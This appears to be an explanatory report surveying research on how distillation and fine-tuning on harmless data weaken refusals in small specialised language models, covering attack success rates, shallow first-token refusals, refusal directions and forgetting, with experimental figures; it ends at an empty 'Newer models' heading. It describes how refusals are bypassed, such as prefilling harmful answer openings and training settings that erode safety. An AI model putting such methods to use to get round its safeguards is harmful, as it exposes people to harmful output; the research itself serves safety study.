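# How distillation and fine-tuning can weaken safety training in small specialised AI models

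## How small specialised models are made and what safety training adds

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute a prediction from a prompt. A small specialised model has few parameters by current standards, from a few hundred million to around thirty billion, and does one kind of work, such as reading clinical notes or sorting legal documents. Developers rarely build one from scratch. Some use distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Others use fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples from their field, and many developers do both.

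Developers usually begin with a model that has had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. Distillation and fine-tuning both change the weights behind that behaviour, and either can weaken it even when nothing in the new data is harmful. The measured losses range from severe to none.

### Why organisations want small models

Money is the most obvious reason. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running language models on an organisation's own servers, estimates costs for a mid-sized hospital that sends 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or 648,000 requests daily. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, that traffic costs about $900,000 a year in the cloud. A server with four A100 graphics processors can handle the same load for a one-time cost of $150,000. The server figure covers only hardware, and GPT-4o is now an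 old model, but with a sixfold difference, the server could still be cheaper even if the estimates are well off.

Small models also answer quickly on ordinary machines. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested them on relation extraction, which means identifying how the people and things in a text are related. A model with 360 million parameters needed an estimated 120 milliseconds per extraction on a desktop processor with no graphics card. Models with 3 billion parameters needed about 45 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card.

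Privacy is another reason to run a small model locally. Clinical notes contain protected health information, and a hospital has to deal with institutional review, contracts and regulation before sending them to an outside service, as *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) points out. Running the model on site reduces the privacy problem but doesn't eliminate it, because data can still leak through logs, poorly secured disks and telemetry.

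A large model often needs more memory than an organisation's own hardware has. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that Google DeepMind lets anyone download. The 31-billion-parameter version takes up 64 gigabytes of memory at normal precision, while the smallest takes 4.6, or 0.8 in a compressed version for phones. A small general model fits but may do poorly at specialised work. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) presents fine-tuning as the solution, and adds that an organisation can fine-tune a model on its own hardware, which keeps the training data in-house.

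### The production steps

A developer first pre-trains a network to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, code and other material. The resulting pre-trained model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Some safety work can happen at this stage. Google DeepMind, for example, filtered Gemma 4's pre-training data to reduce the risk of unsafe output.

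Instruction and safety training come next, often together. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence as training on example answers, then training on preferences (people or programs compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer). Gemma 4's developer removed unsafe and toxic answers from the examples. It also included examples that encourage hedging and refusing, so that the model would invent fewer facts. The developer's written policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

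In the textbook order, distillation comes later, but in practice developers can use it at several stages. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models on a larger model's next-token probabilities. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Gemma 3 used distillation in both pre-training and instruction tuning, and the Gemma 4 developers describe their own recipe as similar. A small model that an organisation downloads may therefore already have been trained by distillation.

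Fine-tuning is normally the last step. The organisation picks a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, as its starting model and trains it on material from its own field. Sometimes the starting model goes through mid-training before it is fine-tuned. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training tools, uses this term for teaching a model a body of knowledge, such as a medical database or a firm's internal documents, before any work on how it should behave.

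### What the student learns from the teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form. Before a model picks a token, it computes a score for every candidate, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, which makes the differences among unlikely candidates easier to see. The training loss then has two parts:

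$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log q(y)\bigr] + \alpha\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

The first part is the cross-entropy with the reference answer $y$. It is large when the student gives the correct token a low probability. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$, both at temperature $T$. It is zero only when the two agree. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts, and the factor $T^2$ keeps that balance steady when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second part as a cross-entropy too. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two versions differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so the choice between them doesn't affect training.

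Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy assistant whether it is fine to double a dose, and the answer can begin with "No", "Ask" (as in "Ask your pharmacist") or "Yes". The reference answer begins with "No". The numbers are invented.

| First token | Teacher logit | Student logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.468 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
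| Ask | 2 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.245 | 0.155 |
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.468 | 0.090 | 0.422 |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.468, or 0.76. The divergence at $T = 2$ is 0.274, and multiplying it by $T^2 = 4$ gives 1.10. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is 0.93.

The direction of the correction matters more than the total. The cross-entropy part lowers the student's probabilities for both "Ask" and "Yes", since the reference answer begins with neither. The divergence part lowers "Yes" but raises "Ask", because the teacher gives "Ask" a reasonable probability as an opening and the student gives it too little. Teacher probabilities carry information about second-best answers that a single reference answer lacks.

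A larger network's output probabilities can carry information about things missing from the training set. Hinton and colleagues used these probabilities to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a 3. After they corrected one setting that made the small network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to images of other digits. It is much less certain whether a small model can learn refusals this way from data with no harmful requests, because handwritten digits are a far simpler case.

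### Soft-target, response and on-policy distillation

Soft-target distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every candidate token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. In its simple form, the method also needs a teacher and student with the same vocabulary of tokens.

Response distillation needs only the teacher's text output. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and trains the student on them as if they were reference answers. In the pharmacy example, a saved answer that begins with "No" doesn't show the student that the teacher might also have begun with "Ask". If the developer collects many answers to the same question, some will begin with "Ask", and the proportions will approach the teacher's probabilities, but developers often collect only one answer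 per question.

Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write, which causes problems when it has to continue from its own mistakes. If the student makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has no examples of how the teacher would continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates each token. Thinking Machines used the reverse divergence for this, which is weighted by the student's probabilities, so the penalty falls mostly on tokens to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one. In the table above, at $T = 1$, the forward divergence is 0.55 and the reverse divergence is 1.26. The only positive term in the reverse divergence comes from "Yes".

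This version also requires the teacher's probabilities, but only for the tokens that the student wrote. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers distillation without these probabilities, where the teacher supplies only text. The student still writes its own answers and receives feedback based on the teacher's answers to the same prompts. Song and Zheng describe one such method, which compares teacher and student answers, derives a list of criteria for each prompt and rewards the student for meeting them.

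None of these methods corrects the student on prompts left out of training. If every prompt concerns contract law, the loss never measures how the student responds to a request for help with a poison. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because a student can match its teacher on everything the training measures and differ from it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that copies of commercial models made without permission may keep strong coding skills while having learned little of the original's safety training.

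### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and usually takes around ten times as many processors as running the model does. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

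A matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA, despite training fewer numbers, learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices.

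Freezing the original weights lets an organisation subtract $BA$ and get its starting model back, but it doesn't protect the safety training while the correction is in place. Every input, including harmful requests, then passes through $W_0 + BA$. Budathoki and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA at rank 8 on harmless instructions, and results on most of their safety tests got worse. The shallowness of refusals in a model helps explain why such a small change can be enough.

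### What safety training instils

The most visible result of safety training is refusal, as when a model declines to explain how to make a weapon. The model is also cautious when it does answer, so its reply to a question about chest pain includes advice to call an ambulance. A well-trained model also states its uncertainty, and admits that it doesn't know whether two drugs interact instead of making something up. It should also resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round refusals with role-play, false credentials or elaborate framing. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that translating a request is sometimes enough, especially into languages with little training data.

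A student model can learn some of these behaviours without the others. It may copy the wording of its teacher's refusals but still comply with a jailbreak, or copy the teacher's confident tone without learning when to stop. Specialised models also have to meet standards for both general and domain safety. General safety means refusing widely recognised harms, roughly the list in Gemma 4's policies. Domain safety means meeting the standards of one field, such as not giving dangerous dosing advice or knowing when to refer a patient to a doctor. A medical model can pass general safety tests, such as those about bombs, and still recommend a harmful dose.

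### How researchers measure it

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If a tester sends 200 such requests and the model answers 30, the rate is 15%. Lower is safer. The "attack" need not involve any trick; often it is just a harmful question. Three collections of test requests come up again and again:

- AdvBench consists of direct harmful instructions.
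- HarmBench covers a broader range of harmful behaviour and has its own trained classifier to score the answers.
- SORRY-Bench is another broad collection of requests that a model ought to refuse, scored by a language model fine-tuned for the job.

Scores from different safety benchmarks are not interchangeable. Budathoki and colleagues tested a small Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, before any distillation. It scored 0% on AdvBench, about 18% on HarmBench and 36% on SORRY-Bench. Part of such a spread can come from how responses are scored, which researchers disagree about.

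A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to answer a nurse who needs to know how much paracetamol is toxic to a toddler, because the question contains the word "toxic".

### Three meanings of "safety was lost"

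Whether a model has become less safe depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a student has an attack success rate of 20%, compared with 3% for its teacher, 8% for its starting model and 60% for the raw pre-trained model. The student is 17 percentage points worse than its teacher and 12 points worse than its starting model, but 40 points better than the raw pre-trained model. Depending on the comparison, a researcher could accurately report either a severe loss of safety or a successful transfer of it.

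Comparing the small model with its teacher is useful to somebody who plans to replace the large model with the small one, and Wang argues for this standard. But the comparison is a poor measure of what the training did, because the small model may have been less safe than the teacher before training began. The right baseline for measuring the effect of training is the starting model, which Budathoki and colleagues use.

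Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to jailbreak prompts, hoping to make them safer. The attack success rate was 3.1% for o1-mini. For a Llama model from Meta, it went from 12.5% before training to 13.9% after, a change that was not statistically significant. For a small Gemma model, it rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. The Llama model ended 10.8 points worse than its teacher, but almost all of that gap existed before the training, whereas almost all of the Gemma model's gap came from the training.

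Comparison with the raw pre-trained model shows how much of the original safety training is left, but this baseline is the hardest to interpret. A model that merely continues text may wander off topic instead of answering a harmful question, which gets scored as safe. Raw models also differ in how much safety material their pre-training included. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses a teacher called SafeLM, whose developers put safety material into pre-training itself, and distils it into students with ordinary pre-training. Some students, such as the one in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, start from a raw model, so for them the second and third comparisons are the same and there was no safety training to lose.

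## Why further training can overwrite refusals

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even though nothing in those examples obviously trains it to do so. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some based on the training loss and others on measurements inside the network. The explanations overlap, and each fits some experiments better than others.

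### The training loss leaves refusals out

Like the distillation losses, the loss in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the examples in the training set. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a second loss that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out, measured on harmful requests paired with refusals. If a change to the weights makes the model better at its new task but ruins its refusals, the fine-tuning loss therefore reflects only the improvement.

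The training loss has no term for preserving refusals, so it does nothing to stop further training from weakening them. This doesn't explain why they weaken, though, because the loss has no term for preserving general knowledge either, and general knowledge often survives better than refusals do.

In some cases, the training loss directly discourages refusals. Models tend to refuse certain harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and training on a helpful answer to such a request pushes the model away from refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested this with 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions and answers. The experimenters rewrote each instruction in four ways and kept the original harmless answers. Before training, the model refused the four sets of rewrites 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. Training on the sets it had refused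 more often weakened its safety more. Training on the 100 original examples did not weaken safety, as the model's harm score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

### Small steps in steep directions

A small change to the weights can do a lot of damage if it goes in the wrong direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, work this out with a Taylor expansion. Let $\theta^*$ be the starting model's weights, $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes, and $\Delta u$ the resulting fall in the average log-probability of safe responses. Then

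$$\Delta u = -\nabla u(\theta^*)^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3)$$

Springer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the starting model is already as safe as it can be, so the first term disappears and only the second remains. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply response probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. Most directions barely affect safe responses, but a few affect them strongly.

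In an invented example, a model has a million weights, and its loss on safe responses has a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and is flat in all the others. A step of length 0.1 along one of the steep directions raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5, which cuts the probability of a typical safe response to less than 1% of what it was. A step of the same length in a random direction lies almost entirely in the flat directions, so on average it raises the loss by a negligible 0.1² × 10,000 / (2 × 1,000,000) = 0.00005.

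If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, it would therefore be harmless. But the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $g$, sets the direction, and Springer and colleagues describe two ways it can lead into the steep region. The gradient may point partly into that region from the start. The distance travelled there then grows in proportion to the training time $t$, and the damage grows as $t^2$. Or the gradient may avoid the region at first and turn towards it as the weights move:

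$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The second term can point into the steep region even when the first doesn't. In that case the distance grows as $t^2$ and the damage as $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The result holds only early in training.

Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but they assume in their proof that the path bends towards the steep region. Measuring the bending takes too much computation for models of this size, so they tested a simpler quantity, an overlap score for how far the finished weight change extends into the steep directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, and had another model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated damaging datasets from safe ones in all but one case. With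 LoRA, there was no clear relation between the score and the damage, which is a serious gap for a theory of small specialised models because many developers use LoRA. Calculating the score also requires the finished weights, so developers can't use it to screen a dataset before training.

Some results also contradict the claim that this effect is "inevitable". LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harm score from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama's barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10.

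### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their pre-trained versions at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

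Two further tests support this. In the first, the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training will usually continue a refusal that has been started for it, because refusals continue that way in ordinary text. The second test gave the safety-trained model the opening of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when the opening was five tokens long, and 57% of the time when it was 40.

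An invented example illustrates how much can depend on the first token of a response. A model always refuses a certain harmful request if it starts with a refusing token, but gives a harmful answer 60% of the time if it starts with a compliant one. The refusing token's logit is initially 3.89 higher than the compliant token's. Fine-tuning then reduces that gap and changes nothing else.

| Change in the gap | Logit gap | Probability of a refusing first token | Probability of a harmful answer |
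|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 98.0% | 1.2% |
| Down by 2 | 1.89 | 86.9% | 7.9% |
| Down by 4 | −0.11 | 47.3% | 31.6% |

The two reductions are the same size, but the second does more than three times as much damage. Many safety tests have the model always pick the most likely token. In such a test, it would refuse this request in both of the first two rows, so a tester would see no change even though half of the safety margin was gone.

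Harmless data can reduce the gap because its answers often begin differently from a chat model's. Many chat models open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas fine-tuning examples often go straight to a summary or a database query. The model gives those abrupt openings a low probability, so the loss on the first tokens is high and the updates there are large. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also change how refusals begin. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on database queries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten training steps, but was only 14.9% after more than 600. With dialogue summaries, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end.

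However, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals much less when they added a warm-up, which means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The attack success rate was 3.8% instead of 23.4% after training on summaries, and 3.3% instead of 15.4% after training on database queries. This complicates the explanation, because the starting model's refusals were just as shallow in both versions. Shallow refusals are easy to break, but whether they break seems to depend on the size of the early steps. Gemma 1.1 7B, which the team trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, hardly changed on either dataset.

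The pattern also appears in models that are newer and much smaller than Llama 2 (2023). In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, and the difference faded after about the thirtieth.

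Different training can reduce this shallowness, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that teaching safety preferences in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 as standard preference training did. The network's internal signal of harm also extends further into an answer than its refusals do. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), activations distinguish harmful content more and more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, at least when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn and measure the activations there.

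### The refusal direction

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. The activations at each layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that harmful and harmless requests produce activations that differ, on average, along one direction in this space. The strength of the activations along that direction largely controlled whether a model refused. Models answered harmful requests when this strength was low and refused harmless ones when it was high.

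Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones (sets of related directions) with up to five dimensions, in which every direction could control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues derived a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request, including crimes, professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks that the model can't perform. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

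If refusals depend on so few directions, fine-tuning could weaken them by disturbing those directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes three ways this could happen. Harmful requests might stop producing strong activations in the refusal region, the region might rotate, or the new task might push activations along the same directions. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction rotated in three models during instruction fine-tuning, mostly early on. The paper only speculates that this rotation may be linked to lost refusals, and a rotated direction can still work. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data. Building the starting model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%.

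Better evidence suggests that recognising harm and refusing it are separate processes, and that fine-tuning mostly damages refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites an earlier study that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations, at different positions in the prompt. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after fine-tuning had made models more willing to answer harmful requests, a simple classifier could still identify those requests from the models' activations.

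Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the same failure through the model's layers in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and translated the activations at each layer into token scores. The scores for openings that refuse still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for openings that comply now rose earlier and ended higher.

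Guo and colleagues also located the cause in the final layer, but their evidence for this is weaker. They copied that layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. However, only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores come after the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the output itself. Doing so would restore most of the margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

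### Are there separate safety weights?

Activations depend on weights, so some researchers have looked for the weights that produce refusals. In 2024, Peng and colleagues randomly changed the weights of safety-trained models and found that refusals persisted within a certain distance of the original weights, then failed abruptly. They called the region where refusals persist the "safety basin". The result agrees with the calculation for random steps, but it is little help in predicting how far a model can move in the directions that fine-tuning takes before refusals fail.

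A model's safety may depend on a very small set of its weights. In a 2024 experiment by Wei and colleagues, cited by Springer and colleagues, altering a particular 3% of a model's weights caused its safety to collapse, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues also found that the weights' effect on safety was unusually concentrated. On average, the steepest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

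After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the curvature in one of the last layer's matrices was 11.2 times higher for refusals but only 1.2 times higher for science questions. Guo and colleagues regard this sharpening as the mechanism of the damage, but it may be a symptom. Their measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows as it becomes less certain. A model that has begun to lose its refusals would therefore show higher curvature whatever the cause. For the same reason, safety training should make the curvature look lower, and Guo and colleagues found it about a hundred times lower in most layers. This finding is a problem for Springer and colleagues' argument, which assumes that the starting model has directions of high curvature.

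Ponkshe and colleagues reached a contrary conclusion in 2025. They looked for directions in weight space that affected only safety and found none, because the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened general ability. If they are right, developers can't protect refusals just by shielding a few safety weights from further training.

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals with or without a large loss of general knowledge, depending on the training method. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate from 6% to 71%. The model lost far more than its refusals, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA training on the same examples is a fairer test of whether safety can fail alone. It raised the attack success rate to 45% but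 lowered the MMLU score by only three points. This can happen even if refusals and knowledge depend on the same weights, because a shared weight can matter much more to a refusal than to a history question.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat lost refusals as another case of it, with safety training as the first task and fine-tuning as the second. One standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered to the first task:

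$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is a weight's value after safety training, $F_i$ measures the weight's importance to safety, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the second-order term from the earlier expansion, simplified to treat each weight separately. It adds back an approximation of the safety loss that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out.

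Alssum and colleagues tested several remedies for forgetting on three tasks and three model families, and found that the remedies kept attack success rates lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. The most effective remedy mixed stored refusals into the new training data. This is only weak evidence for the forgetting explanation, because training on refusals ought to help preserve them whatever the cause of the damage. Forgetting also describes the result more than the mechanism, and doesn't by itself explain why a model would lose its refusals before its general knowledge.

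### Where the predictions differ

Fine-tuning examples that push against refusals add to the damage, but most of it remains without them. Guo and colleagues tested two published methods for ranking examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave Llama 3.1 an attack success rate of 76%. With the 100 least conflicting examples, the rate was 53% by one method and 67% by the other. On a version of Llama trained with 10,000 extra examples of refusals, the second method raised the rate from 63% to 71%.

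These rates seem to conflict with *Safety Offset Learning*, where 100 ordinary Alpaca examples did no harm. The training method may explain the difference. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 2.4%, lower than before training.

The explanations also differ on when the damage should occur. If Qi and colleagues are right, most of it should come in the first few steps, when the model is adjusting to new openings, and their ten-step results fit this. If forgetting is gradual, the damage should build up with more data. Guo and colleagues' LoRA results fit that better, with 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 45% after training on 5,000. Both processes may be real, with large early steps causing the rapid damage and long training causing the gradual damage. Testing the fourth-power law would require many measurements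 early in training, where the curve should start almost flat and then climb steeply.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about which data is dangerous. If abrupt openings cause the damage, narrow tasks such as summarising should be among the worst, as they were for Llama 2. But *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compared seven chat models and found that general instruction data weakened refusals, while narrow task data mostly didn't. Practice at answering every kind of request may teach a model to comply in general, which an explanation based only on first tokens would not predict.

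The last disagreement is over whether fine-tuning erases refusals or only overrides them. Refusals should take much less data to restore if they were only overridden. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. This favours overriding, although a fair comparison would also count how many examples a raw pre-trained model needs. They also present as evidence that forcing the answer to begin with an apology cut one model's attack success rate from 86% to 35%. But Qi and colleagues got an even larger drop from the raw version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to override.

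### Does small size itself matter?

A small model could be more fragile simply because it has fewer weights. Each weight then has to serve more purposes, so learning a new task is more likely to disturb an old one. The calculation for random steps also suggests this. Expected damage is inversely proportional to the number of weights, so with everything else equal, a model a tenth of the size would have ten times the damage. Fine-tuning steps aren't random, however, so the calculation is only suggestive.

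Comparisons between existing models don't settle whether smaller models lose their refusals more easily. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen from 1.24 to 3.42 on the harm scale, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama only from 1.11 to 1.38. But the two models come from different companies and had different safety training. Larger models can also lose refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports one clear loss from narrow task data, in a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that answered 23 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests after training on mathematics problems.

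The other possibility is that small models start with less safety training, or with training that suits them less well. Fu and colleagues gave extra safety training to five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They used on-policy distillation, with a safety-prompted copy of each model as its teacher. The method's advantage over other safety training was largest in the small models, at 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 for the smallest. Those models could evidently behave more safely than their original training had taught them to. But a model that learns to refuse may not keep refusing after more training.

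More safety training doesn't reliably make refusals last. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on either 256 or 10,000 extra examples of refusals, after which every version had an attack success rate of 0%. They then did full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Extra refusal examples | Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 63.6% |
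| 256 | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 67.5% |

The 256 examples made both models look perfectly safe at first, but after fine-tuning the models were less safe than they would have been without the extra training. The 10,000 examples helped Llama but not Qwen. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need to compare models of one design in several sizes, all given the same safety training and fine-tuning. If capacity is the problem, smaller models should lose more of their safety behaviour. If the problem is only that small models have had less safety training, the loss should be about the same at every size.

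## Experiments that fine-tune on harmless general data

Much of the research on lost refusals goes back to an experiment from October 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests, trained them on ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them again. One was Llama 2 7B Chat, which they fine-tuned in full with the officially recommended settings. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. (Qi also led the later work on shallow refusals.)

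They trained both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection written by people. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. For each dataset, they kept the same standing instructions in the prompt before and after training, so those instructions can't explain the change.

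| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples did far more damage, with rates of 80.0% for Llama and 91.8% for GPT-3.5. After training on harmless data, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than other kinds.

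Training settings also affected the harmfulness rate. The recommended settings for Llama were a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which controls the size of each update, and a batch size of 128, which is the number of examples behind each update. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, the harmfulness rate generally rose. Smaller batches produce more updates per pass through the data and make each update noisier. Extra passes didn't reliably raise the rate, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

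### Newer models

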